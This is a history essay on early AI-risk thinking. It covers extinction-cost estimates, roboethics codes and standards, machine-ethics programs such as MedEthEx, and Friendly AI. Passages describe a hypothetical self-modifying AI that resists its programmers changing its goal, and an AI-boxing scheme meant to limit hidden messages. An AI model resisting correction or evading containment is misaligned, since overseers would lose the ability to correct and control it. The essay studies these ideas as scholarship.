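The cost of prevention is just as uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), written as part of an attempt to analyse the risk from superintelligence, put the yearly cost of lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percent between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. At Posner's price of $600 trillion, a reduction of that size (taken as one chance in 10,000) is worth $60 billion, which could be far more or far less than it costs. AI Impacts planned a companion article on the benefits, which it still listed as forthcoming in 2018.

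Governments can spend money on telescopes to look for asteroids, and astronomers can count how many large ones they have found. In 2004 Posner could not name anything comparable for AI. Even with an agreed probability of catastrophe, a government could have set a budget but would have had no project to spend it on.

### What economists did with the method

Other researchers soon applied similar reasoning to extinction. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction was very unlikely, because it would save all future human lives. He used asteroids as his example. The Lifeboat Foundation, which he advised, reported his estimate that protection against asteroids would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved.

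Posner counted one unborn person for each living one, and counting more raises the cost of extinction enormously. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation with 3 quadrillion future people. At Posner's value of $50,000 per life, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, or 250,000 times his figure. That would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on stopping asteroids, more than nine times the world's annual economic output. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with the calculation.

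In work summarised by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that the possibility of one catastrophe changes how much a society should pay to avoid another. Assessing each danger separately, as Posner did, can therefore mislead.

Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, trace similar arguments from Matheny through a 2016 study of climate change and a 2017 study of pandemics. The examples they list do not include AI, although Matheny himself became the founding director of a centre at Georgetown University that studies policy on AI and other technologies. The method seems to have spread most easily to dangers for which somebody could estimate the frequency or the cost of a precaution.

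### The Cambridge centre

The University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts* describes Rees as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He set it up in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also became a major donor to AI safety.

The centre's interest in AI came mainly from Tallinn, who had become worried after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Price has recalled sharing a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011, when Tallinn said he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price brought him to Cambridge, where Rees was already well known for warning about catastrophes. Rees's book probably helped make the centre respectable, and the centre's mixture of risks looks much like the book's, but the questions about AI reached Cambridge from the Friendly AI program.

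Most of the centre's work on AI has concerned policy. In 2018 its researchers helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, governments and propagandists might use AI. In 2020 they contributed to a long list of ways for AI developers to prove their claims about safety, and in 2024 to a study of how governments could regulate AI through the supply of computer chips. The history of AI safety by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone appeared in a 2023 volume that Rees edited with colleagues from the centre. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's first executive director, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that talk of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence was exaggerated and could cause one.

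Some of these questions are tractable. A researcher can find out how many companies make advanced chips, or whether a regulator could count the chips. *Our Final Hour* contains none of this, and such research became useful only after AI developers started buying enormous numbers of chips.

Rees's proposals for AI became somewhat more definite as the technology improved. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, wrote that many people thought the field already needed guidelines for "responsible innovation". Rees (2023) called for regulation and for thorough testing before companies released systems widely.

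The centre is some evidence against the claim that a warning needs a tractable problem to become a field. It began with a broad worry about human survival and no particular problem to solve, yet it has kept its staff, publications and funding for more than a decade. A defender of the claim can answer that, on AI, the centre joined a field that others had already started. That answer is less convincing for the centre's work on catastrophic risk in general, where Rees's concern with many dangers at once has lasted much better than his few pages on machines.

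## Roboethics: rules for the people who build robots

While Joy, Rees and Posner wrote about robots from outside robotics, a group of roboticists tried to write rules for their own profession. They were led by Gianmarco Veruggio of Italy's National Research Council in Genoa. In 2002 he coined the word "roboethics" for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. He liked the word partly because it recalled the older field of bioethics.

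### From Sanremo to a roadmap

In January 2004 Veruggio's School of Robotics, together with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists debated with roboticists for two days. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) argued that the matter was urgent because nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only after shocking events, when much of the public already wanted to stop or control it. He hoped that roboticists would start earlier.

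Joy had drawn much the same lesson from the atomic bomb, and Veruggio knew his essay. He listed Joy among those who had sounded an "apocalyptic alarm", along with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had warned about intelligent robots that copy themselves. Veruggio thought such questions were justified but sometimes put too dramatically. He then turned to weapons, surgery, jobs and legal responsibility.

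The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui noticed three attitudes among the roboticists at Sanremo. Some thought their work was purely technical and took no interest in ethics. Some cared about immediate questions, such as how robots should treat elderly people. Others cared about long-term questions, and Cerqui's example was the technological gap between rich and poor countries. By her account, the roboticists' main concerns did not include whether machines might escape human control.

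EURON, a European Commission-funded network of robotics researchers, then paid for a workshop in Genoa in early 2006 that led to the 42-page *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006). In a conference paper with almost the same title, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio credited more than 50 scientists and technologists with contributions. More than 50 other specialists from Europe, the United States and Japan had offered to comment on the draft. The organisers had picked people who were already interested in applied ethics, so these numbers are weak evidence about roboticists in general. But they do show that Veruggio could recruit people, which Joy never seriously tried to do.

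The contributors said they had no authority to issue a declaration of principles and no easy answers to offer. They produced a first list of sensitive problems, which they expected others to correct and extend.

### Ten years ahead, and only people

Veruggio's group limited the Roadmap to about the next ten years, because they could base forecasts of that length on existing robots. They called it "premature" to discuss robots with consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity, and for the same reason did not ask whether robots deserve rights.

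They didn't mention superintelligence in this passage, but a ten-year limit left little room for it. They knew about the subject. Their bibliography includes Joy's essay and a 2003 article by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI, and they described building a robot that could surpass human intelligence as one of the most ambitious aims of robotics. They also worried about losing control on a smaller scale. A robot that learns from experience can act in ways its designers did not predict, so they wanted operators to be able to restrict a robot's autonomy whenever correct behaviour was not guaranteed.

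The group also covered only the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, and left out any "artificial ethics" inside the robot. It presented this as a choice for the first edition, because military robots, terrorism and implants seemed more pressing and because it thought nobody could successfully put ethics into robots until roboethics had taken root in society. In a column for The Engineer, Veruggio gave the more basic reason that ethics requires a person with free will, and a robot is not one. If he is right, later editions should leave out artificial ethics too.

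*Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), published in a journal issue on ethics and robots, repeated both limits. The philosopher Peter Asaro disagreed in the same issue. He argued that researchers should study three things together: the ethics of designers, the ethics built into robots, and the way people treat robots. His reason was that robots might gradually become more like moral agents as they gained abilities. Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, was closer to Veruggio. He thought questions about how people and robots interact were less ambitious in theory than questions about moral machines, but more important in practice. Asaro and Capurro could both be right, since Asaro was mostly concerned with where the technology was heading and Capurro with what needed attention first. Other researchers, working under the name of machine ethics, did try to write programs that make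 moral judgements.

### What the recommendations asked people to do

The Roadmap covers eight kinds of robots, from factory arms to toys. For each, it lists benefits, problems and recommendations. The entry on military robots covers intelligent weapons, robot soldiers and equipment such as powered suits that make human soldiers stronger.

The contributors expected an army with such machines to be stronger and to lose fewer of its own soldiers. They also suggested that robots might behave more ethically than people because they have no emotions. Their list of problems was longer:

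- Robots may be unable to cope with the complexity of a battlefield.
- Machine learning may make their behaviour unpredictable.
- It may be unclear who is liable for a robot's mistakes or crimes.
- Soldiers may suffer psychologically from serving beside robots, or have trouble telling robots from people.
- Soldiers with enhanced bodies may suffer from stress and lose some of their humanity.

They then recommended public debate about the problems facing democracies, more critical thinking among roboticists who do military research, and working groups inside existing organisations to handle compliance with international rules.

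Veruggio's group had borrowed a definition of a recommendation as advice that is "neither legally nor morally binding". Almost anyone could act on advice like this. A roboticist in a weapons laboratory could start a discussion with her colleagues, but she couldn't tell when they had thought critically enough. A professional society could set up a working group, and an outsider could check that it existed, but its existence wouldn't make any weapon more predictable. None of the entry's recommendations was to study the unpredictability that the contributors had just listed.

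This entry contained a hard research question. In a 2008 article that Capurro quotes, the roboticist Noel Sharkey reported that coalition forces had sent more than 5,000 mobile robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly for surveillance and bomb disposal. He argued that no computer could tell fighters from innocent people at close quarters, partly because a program needs a clear definition of a noncombatant and nobody had one. A computer scientist could at least try to prove him wrong. The Roadmap noted the general difficulty but asked for a debate about it.

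The entry on health care has a similar gap. The contributors warned that a surgical robot could kill a patient if it broke down, and they recommended "high security and reliability" and a joint committee with specialists in bioethics. Engineers already aimed for reliability and knew how to measure it, so the advice gave them no new question.

The contributors were much more specific about humanoid robots. They wanted each robot to have a serial number, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, encryption for private data, and locks against illegal use. The recorder easily meets the definition of a tractable problem, because an engineer can install one, let the robot knock over a shelf, and see whether a colleague can work out why from the recording. But it was one item among dozens, and Veruggio's group addressed it to committees that write industrial standards. The Roadmap closes with four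 recommendations, all about organising and talking: bring roboethics to the European Union's ethics advisers, build an international community, open an interest group inside EURON, and encourage public discussion.

### Committees, charters and standards

Some of this organising had already begun in 2004, when the robotics society of IEEE, an international association of engineers, set up a technical committee on roboethics. Veruggio later became one of its chairs, and the committee organised workshops at IEEE's main robotics conference, including those in Barcelona in 2005, Kobe in 2009 and Shanghai in 2011. The Shanghai programme covered surgery, jobs, liability and nuclear waste, much as the Roadmap had. But its first listed topic was decision procedures for moral behaviour, which Veruggio's group had deliberately left out five years earlier.

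In March 2007, South Korea's industry ministry promised to finish a Robot Ethics Charter that year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007). Reuters reported that a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists was writing rules to protect people from harm and robots from abuse. The charter would probably follow the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. The toy designer Mark Tilden told National Geographic that giving robots morals was "like teaching an ant to yodel". Veruggio welcomed the charter but expected it to take much longer. He wrote that a charter should contain answers, and that people in roboethics were still working out the questions.

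He was probably right. South Korea's *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, passed in 2008, treats the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use robots, which is Veruggio's idea of ethics rather than Asimov's. The act's decree, in the version from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), has articles on an advisory committee for robot ethics and on the charter's content. The version of the act from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) still has an article on enacting the charter.

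It is unclear whether the government ever formally issued a charter. Park, Cho and Lim (2024) describe principles from 2018 as the country's first official AI ethics principles in *A Tough Balancing Act*. This would be odd if a charter had been in force for a decade, although they may not have counted robots as AI. Meanwhile, the legislators added articles on safety certification and compulsory insurance for robots that operate outdoors. An insurance requirement does more about liability than a charter could, because it obliges someone to pay the injured person.

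Park and colleagues say the government's general approach to AI is to promote it first and regulate it later. Its ethical standards of 2020 were not binding, and one of their stated aims was to avoid constraining research and industrial growth. But legislators wrote the content of the voluntary 2018 principles into a statute on information technology, and in December 2024 the National Assembly adopted a broad act on AI. The Goethe-Institut reports that the act was to take effect on 22 January 2026.

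British researchers began with principles and moved on to procedures. In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, brought together specialists who wrote five principles for robotics, which had no legal force. The specialists held that people, not robots, are responsible for what robots do, that a robot should not deceive vulnerable users about being a machine, and that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. They also opposed designing robots mainly to kill people, except in the interests of national security.

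In 2016 Britain's standards body published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. It applies the methods of safety engineering to ethics. A designer lists ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or excessive dependence on the robot, then judges how serious each one is and looks for ways to reduce it. A company can follow the guide with its own staff, and an outsider can check whether it did. The standards body revised the guide in 2023, and it is still voluntary.

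IEEE made the procedures more exact. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how a company can ask the people a system will affect what they value, turn those values into design requirements and check that the finished system meets them. IEEE 7001 sets measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, helped write the EPSRC principles and BS 8611 and led the group behind IEEE 7001. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), he and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. Veruggio's group had recommended one eleven years earlier, but Winfield and Jirotka may have reached the idea independently, since the comparison with aircraft is obvious.

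The European Parliament went furthest. In 2017 it asked for new civil law on robots and attached a code of conduct for robotics engineers. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually have legal status as "electronic persons". Many specialists in robotics and law protested, partly because manufacturers might use this status to escape responsibility, and the European Commission did not propose it.

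The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties on companies and people. Developers of systems the law classes as high-risk will have to design them to record events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. These requirements, which had not taken effect by October 2026, resemble the recorder and the limits on autonomy in the Roadmap. The law does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so it does not cover the subject of one of the Roadmap's most troubling entries. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

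### Whether leaving out the long-term danger explains the result

Roboethics does well on the tests for whether an effort lasted. Many people who were not at Sanremo or Genoa took up the subject. Capurro's survey, updated until 2020, lists years of conferences, an MIT Press collection from 2012 and a textbook from 2016. The European Union paid for follow-up projects from 2005 to 2011. The Roadmap raised questions about liability, privacy and dependence on machines that current standards and laws still address, although now for AI in general and not only for robots. Veruggio deserves only part of the credit, because self-driving cars and the spread of machine learning would have pushed legislators to act without him.

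The group achieved this without a central technical problem. This seriously challenges the claim that a warning needs a tractable problem to become a field, at least if "tractable" means technical. But the definition used here requires only that an outsider can start work and recognise progress. A lawyer can ask who should pay when a learning robot injures someone, begin with existing cases and expect other lawyers to find the flaws in her answer. A defender of the claim can therefore say that roboethics had many small tractable problems, most of them legal or practical. This defence weakens the claim, because almost any subject that interests lawyers contains some questions like these.

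A defender might also argue, with good reason, that roboethics lasted only because its founders left out the long-term danger. Standards committees write rules for products that companies sell, and courts act only after someone has been harmed. As early as 2005, Veruggio pointed out that every research proposal to the European Commission had to include a section on ethical issues. Someone applying for money to build a surgical robot could use advice about patient safety, but had little use for advice about superintelligence. South Korean legislators also seem to have found a code for people easier to put into law than rules for robots.

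"Only" is too strong, however. The Cambridge centre that Rees co-founded kept human extinction as its subject and has also lasted. People interested in robot ethics were also willing to hear about the long-term danger. At a 2009 conference on computing and philosophy, Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, and two colleagues gave a paper on machine ethics and superintelligence. Another speaker presented a proposal for introducing roboethics to Japan, and Capurro lists both talks in his survey. But a few talks don't amount to a research programme, and they can't show whether roboethics would have kept its support if the Roadmap had focused on superintelligence.

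If the defender is right anyway, roboethics is not an example of Joy's warning becoming a field, because Veruggio's group kept the general worry about robots but replaced the catastrophe with questions about present-day machines. The case would still be evidence against the claim as applied to all warnings about AI, but much weaker evidence against a narrower claim about warnings of distant catastrophe.

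## Machine ethics: programs that make moral judgements

Veruggio's group wrote for the people who design and use robots and did not cover ethics built into the machines. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wanted to build ethics into machines. They helped to organise the first international symposium on machine ethics in 2005, according to their article *Robot Be Good*.

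Most of the projects at the symposium were small, such as a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. But Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which called for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. The Andersons only wanted to find out whether a computer could work out the right thing to do in even one kind of situation.

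Their first program, JEREMY, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, under which the right action produces the most pleasure, minus displeasure, for everyone affected. The user estimates how pleasant an action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. A party that would very likely delight the host (2 × 0.8) and might mildly annoy a neighbour (−1 × 0.5) scores 1.1.

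In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen explained why they gave up this theory. Most ethicists think it permits too much, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons hoped that a program could extract a method from cases on which ethicists already agree. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they describe this gap in ethical theory as a major reason for Susan Anderson's interest in the project.

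### How MedEthEx handles a refusal

MedEthEx covers a single dilemma in medicine. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker recommends, the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program scores both actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores for harm and good run from −2 to +2. An action scores −2 on harm if it would probably let the patient suffer severe, preventable harm, and +2 if it would probably prevent such harm. On autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient makes it with enough understanding and without outside pressure or the influence of things like pain or irrational fear.

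One of the published cases concerns a man with incurable cancer. He refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. In another, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The team gave these scores:

| Case and action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
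|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cancer: accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Cancer: difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Antibiotic: try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Antibiotic: accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Antibiotic: difference | +4 | +4 | −3 |

The team took the right answers from the work of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had written a book on making decisions for other people, and from the judgement of its own ethicist. The ethicists held that the health worker should try again with the cancer patient but accept the other man's refusal, even though he will probably die.

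The team then used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The resulting rule sets minimum differences between the scores of two actions. Under one of its conditions, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 point better on avoiding harm and at most 2 points worse on autonomy, whatever its score on doing good. Trying again with the cancer patient meets this condition because it is 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. Trying again in the antibiotic case does not, because it is 3 points worse on autonomy.

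The program found four such conditions, and an action needs to meet only one. In plain English, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 possible cases, and made four incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each. The cases vary in preventable harm (absent, moderate or severe), lost benefit (the same three levels) and whether the decision is fully autonomous. The finished rule favours trying again in seven cases and accepting the refusal in eleven. An ethicist could have written all 18 answers in a short table, so learning the rule from four cases is less impressive than it sounds.

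The program also leaves the hardest part to the user, who has to decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous. If a nurse thought the man who refused the antibiotic was under pressure from his church, she would score his autonomy at +1 instead of +2, and MedEthEx would advise her to try again.

Still, this was a tractable problem. Another programmer could apply a standard technique to the published scores and test the rule on a new case on which ethicists agree. The team admitted that the method works only where the experts agree. They started with an adviser partly because they thought the public would accept one more readily than a machine that acts on its own moral judgement. They wanted to build such a machine too. Later the Andersons programmed a small humanoid robot to decide when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to alert a doctor.

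### Rules from above and habits from below

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University, tried to survey the whole subject in *Moral Machines* (2008). They had already explained their worries in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), written with the consultant Iva Smit. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using one of his credit cards, and when he finally tried to buy petrol with it, a computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and refused it. A blocked card is a minor problem, but they asked how people would feel if a medical computer refused someone a life-saving operation. They didn't think advanced robots would "enslave or exterminate us", and they called some such fears farfetched.

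*Moral Machines* took the risks of ordinary software seriously. Philosophy Now's review quotes the book's warning of a catastrophic incident caused by a computer's decision.

Wallach and Allen divided the possible designs into two kinds. In a top-down design, the programmer starts with an ethical theory, such as the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism or Asimov's laws, and turns it into instructions. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour through experience, as a child does, or through simulated evolution. Wallach (2010) explained that bottom-up designs need no explicit idea of what is right or just.

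Allen (2010), in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the strengths and weaknesses of explicit rules and of systems that learn. Explicit rules can explain a decision, but they are hard to write. "Never borrow a tool without asking", for example, could stop a robot from taking a neighbour's ladder to get a child out of a burning house. Some rules would also require more information than any machine could collect. A system that learns can cope with situations its designers didn't foresee, but once it becomes complex, people often can't tell why it did what it did, which is now a common complaint about large language models.

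MedEthEx combines both approaches, taking its duties from ethical theory and their relative weight from cases. Wallach and Allen also wanted a combination, and proposed that a machine should have trained reactions, check the results against principles afterwards, and retrain itself if it had done harm. Allen admitted that this was very hard and might be the point where the project becomes science fiction.

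A review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that the book's treatment of top-down designs owed more to philosophy than to engineering. The reviewer had a point, because the book concluded that top-down theories are unworkable for real-time decisions. Yet two computer scientists, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, had already written a logic program for trolley problems, the standard puzzles about whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

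It was also unclear how to tell whether a moral machine had succeeded. Allen and colleagues wrote that engineers are good at well-specified tasks, but that there is "no clear task specification for moral behavior". One proposal was a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. Allen and colleagues worried that acting like a person might be too low a standard. The test would also fail a machine that was conspicuously more honest than people. Machine ethics therefore lacked a tractable general aim, although it contained some tractable problems.

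### The dispute over superhuman AI

People who worried about superhuman AI thought machine ethics took the risk too lightly. Bayesian Investor's 2009 blog review of *Moral Machines* called the book complacent. Allen and Wallach answered this kind of criticism in a later chapter, which the post *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI* quotes at length. They wrote that the machine ethics community and the group around the Singularity Institute were separate and disagreed about how soon very capable machines would arrive. They agreed that a method for keeping a machine's goals stable would be valuable, but asked whether anyone would develop one.

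The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2013) rejected the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. He complained that most papers on machine ethics were purely philosophical and merely argued about which moral code to install. He thought no code could satisfy everyone, because ethical norms are not universal. He argued that even a machine that passed a Moral Turing Test would sometimes act immorally, as people do. He wanted a new field of safety engineering to produce machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding".

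Yampolskiy's complaint about the literature was probably fair, though it hardly applies to the Andersons, who had built a working program. His argument from moral disagreement is weaker. Allen pointed out that followers of very different philosophies agree about a great deal in practice, such as that it is wrong to stab a stranger on a train. Laws also differ between countries, so somebody would have to choose which laws Yampolskiy's machines should obey.

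He gave a better reason in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. If people let machines make decisions about life and death, they may never get that power back, and they have no way to punish a machine that decides badly. This would be true even if the machine had excellent moral judgement. The argument has little force against MedEthEx, which only gives advice, but it applies to the autonomous machines that the Andersons hoped to build eventually.

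Yampolskiy's own proposals were more concrete than most. He suggested keeping a superhuman AI in a sealed environment and asking it only "safe questions", which people could answer without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, and each takes three years to test. She could ask the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, so it has almost no room for a hidden message, and the worst result is a three-year delay that might have happened anyway. But few important questions offer a choice between two known answers, so a machine under these restrictions wouldn't be much use.

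Muehlhauser objected that safety engineering might be enough for limited systems, but that a fully autonomous machine would need to have the same goals as people. Yampolskiy conceded that his approach could not make such machines safe. He thought nothing could, and that people should not build them, but he expected somebody would. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute rejected proposals to constrain an AI's behaviour and called for systems with "human-friendly values". This is hard to reconcile with sealing an AI in a box, and it sounds a lot like the machine ethics he had called a mistake. Muehlhauser was more consistent. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), he and Louie Helm looked for a version of machine ethics that would suit superhuman AI.

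Allen criticised Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) in a reply printed with it. Yudkowsky had warned designers against giving a system the wrong goal, and against assuming that a system which works in tests will work elsewhere. Allen thought these warnings could hardly be faulted, but he compared them to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high". He asked where people who want to program Friendly AI should begin. He noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing published after 2004, although other researchers had since proposed quite specific designs for well-behaved machines. He also objected that Yudkowsky skipped ahead to superhuman AI without explaining how it got there. A machine that reasons from explicit rules might fail differently from one that learns, and a descendant of self-driving cars might pose different dangers from a descendant of military robots.

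Allen was right that a reader of that chapter would not have known where to start, and that the route to advanced AI affects the danger. The most capable systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of text and practice, so a safety method that depends on a programmer writing down the machine's goals doesn't easily apply to them. MedEthEx has the same problem, because its users score each duty by hand. Allen also did not show that the danger Yudkowsky described was unreal. Even if the Andersons' method worked perfectly on every treatment refusal in every hospital, it would not show how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers.

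### What became of it

Outsiders took up machine ethics. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to keep armed robots within the laws of war, and Allen reported that the US Army and Navy were funding research on ethical behaviour in robots. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research gave a group of universities $7.5 million to study moral reasoning in robots. By 2010 Allen had moved on to building software to map the discipline of philosophy. The Andersons kept working on machine ethics for many more years.

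Progress on their original problem was slow. Nobody seems to have built another program to advise on clinical ethics until researchers in Munich developed *METHAD*. It uses the same principles of medical ethics as MedEthEx but a different learning technique, based on a network of causes and effects. METHAD was also a prototype, and the Munich institute's page on it now lists the project as finished.

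Language models then revived the subject on a much larger scale. *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, describes a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, whereas the Andersons had trained MedEthEx on four. Both teams drew on a 1951 article by the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed deriving moral principles from people's considered judgements about particular cases.

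Other researchers test the moral judgement of models that companies trained for general use. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models could reverse their advice when a question was reworded so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. The Andersons had listed consistency first among the qualities of a good ethical theory, and they chose their learning technique partly because it let them check a rule for consistency automatically. Nobody can check a large language model this way, so researchers have to look for contradictions by asking it questions.

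*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses the weakness of the Moral Turing Test more directly. A model might give the right answer only because it was trained on similar ones, so Haas and her colleagues want tests of whether its answers depend on the morally relevant details.

These researchers are still working on how to judge a moral machine, a question Allen and his colleagues left open in 2006. Work on how to build one has changed much more. Few people now write out duties and score them, and teaching models what people value is largely part of AI safety. The earlier field probably did little to cause the revival, because millions of people began asking chatbots for advice, and somebody would have tested the answers even if the Andersons had never written a program.

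Machine ethics gives some support to the claim that a tractable problem is enough to start a research field, since the Andersons posed such a problem and other people worked on it. But the field stayed small for more than a decade, even though the work needed only ordinary computers and a few willing ethicists. If tractability was enough to start the field, something else must have limited its growth.

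## Friendly AI: a warning rewritten as a design problem

The Friendly AI program began with an enormous aim and very little for outsiders to do, unlike machine ethics, which began with a small problem that other people could work on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. A wiki chronicle, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives the institute's official purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The same chronicle dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003.

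Over the next ten years, he and his colleagues wrote less about the machine and more about the problems somebody would have to solve before building it. Four texts, from 2001, 2004, 2008 and 2010, show this change.

### A design for a machine that accepts correction

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes, at nearly book length, a design for an AI meant to benefit people and not harm them, however intelligent it became. This aim ruled out any method that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, since such a method would fail as the AI improved.

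He divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting a particular decision right, acquisition means building an AI that can learn what is right, and structure means building one that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was specific to Friendly AI, because researchers would have to solve the general problem of learning anyway before they could build an AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

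*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the same year, illustrates the problem of structure with a car factory. Suppose an AI that can rewrite itself has one absolute goal, to paint cars green, and the factory decides it wants red cars. The AI predicts that if the programmers change its goal, it will paint fewer cars green. Its current goal makes that a bad result, so it resists the change. It would also resist any attempt to make its goals easier to change later.

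Yudkowsky's solution was to make the goal a guess about what the programmers intend, and to make their statements evidence for or against it. If a programmer types "green" on Monday and "red" on Tuesday, the AI should conclude that she has probably noticed a mistake, just as it would if she corrected a statement about the colour of the sky. Programmers would have to build this in early, because an AI already able to resist them might not let them add it.

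This was an advance on the usual fear of a disobedient machine because it identified a specific property of a goal that would cause the disobedience. Researchers later gave similar ideas a mathematical form, but in 2001 it was still part of a plan for building AI. The institute believed true AI might be possible within ten years. Yudkowsky expected people to be building research versions of Friendly AI within a year or two, and estimated that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming needed for the rest of it. He also hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to advise other AI projects.

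### Why not a ban?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also replied to Bill Joy, objecting to his use of the word "we". He argued that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could end world hunger much more easily. Even if the United States and most other countries banned the research, computers would keep getting cheaper. The countries that had refused to join would then be able to build AI, followed by small groups and eventually one programmer in a basement. He suggested that anyone who thought a worldwide ban was possible should first try to get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

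Yudkowsky was nearly as pessimistic about regulation. A law can force programmers to write code that looks sensibly modular, but it can't make them understand why it should be. Similarly, an inspector could check whether an AI had a particular feature, but not whether its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained its goals to it. He expected legislators to prefer something like Asimov's laws, which he considered unworkable. He thought informal pressure from people who understood the subject would do more good.

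His alternative was "selective support", which means choosing the technology you want and helping it arrive first. A campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power to impose one, but a few people who support a research project can make some progress at once. This was probably the most important advantage he saw in a technical approach.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody could slow the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky reasoned that faster computers make AI easier to build but do nothing to make it Friendly, so waiting only makes the situation worse. If governments could restrict computing power, the same reasoning would favour doing so. By 2023 he had changed his mind and was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development.

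In the institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky and colleagues said a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, but they still included international cooperation among the subjects that needed research. They wanted to prevent an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win.

### Why not a conscience module?

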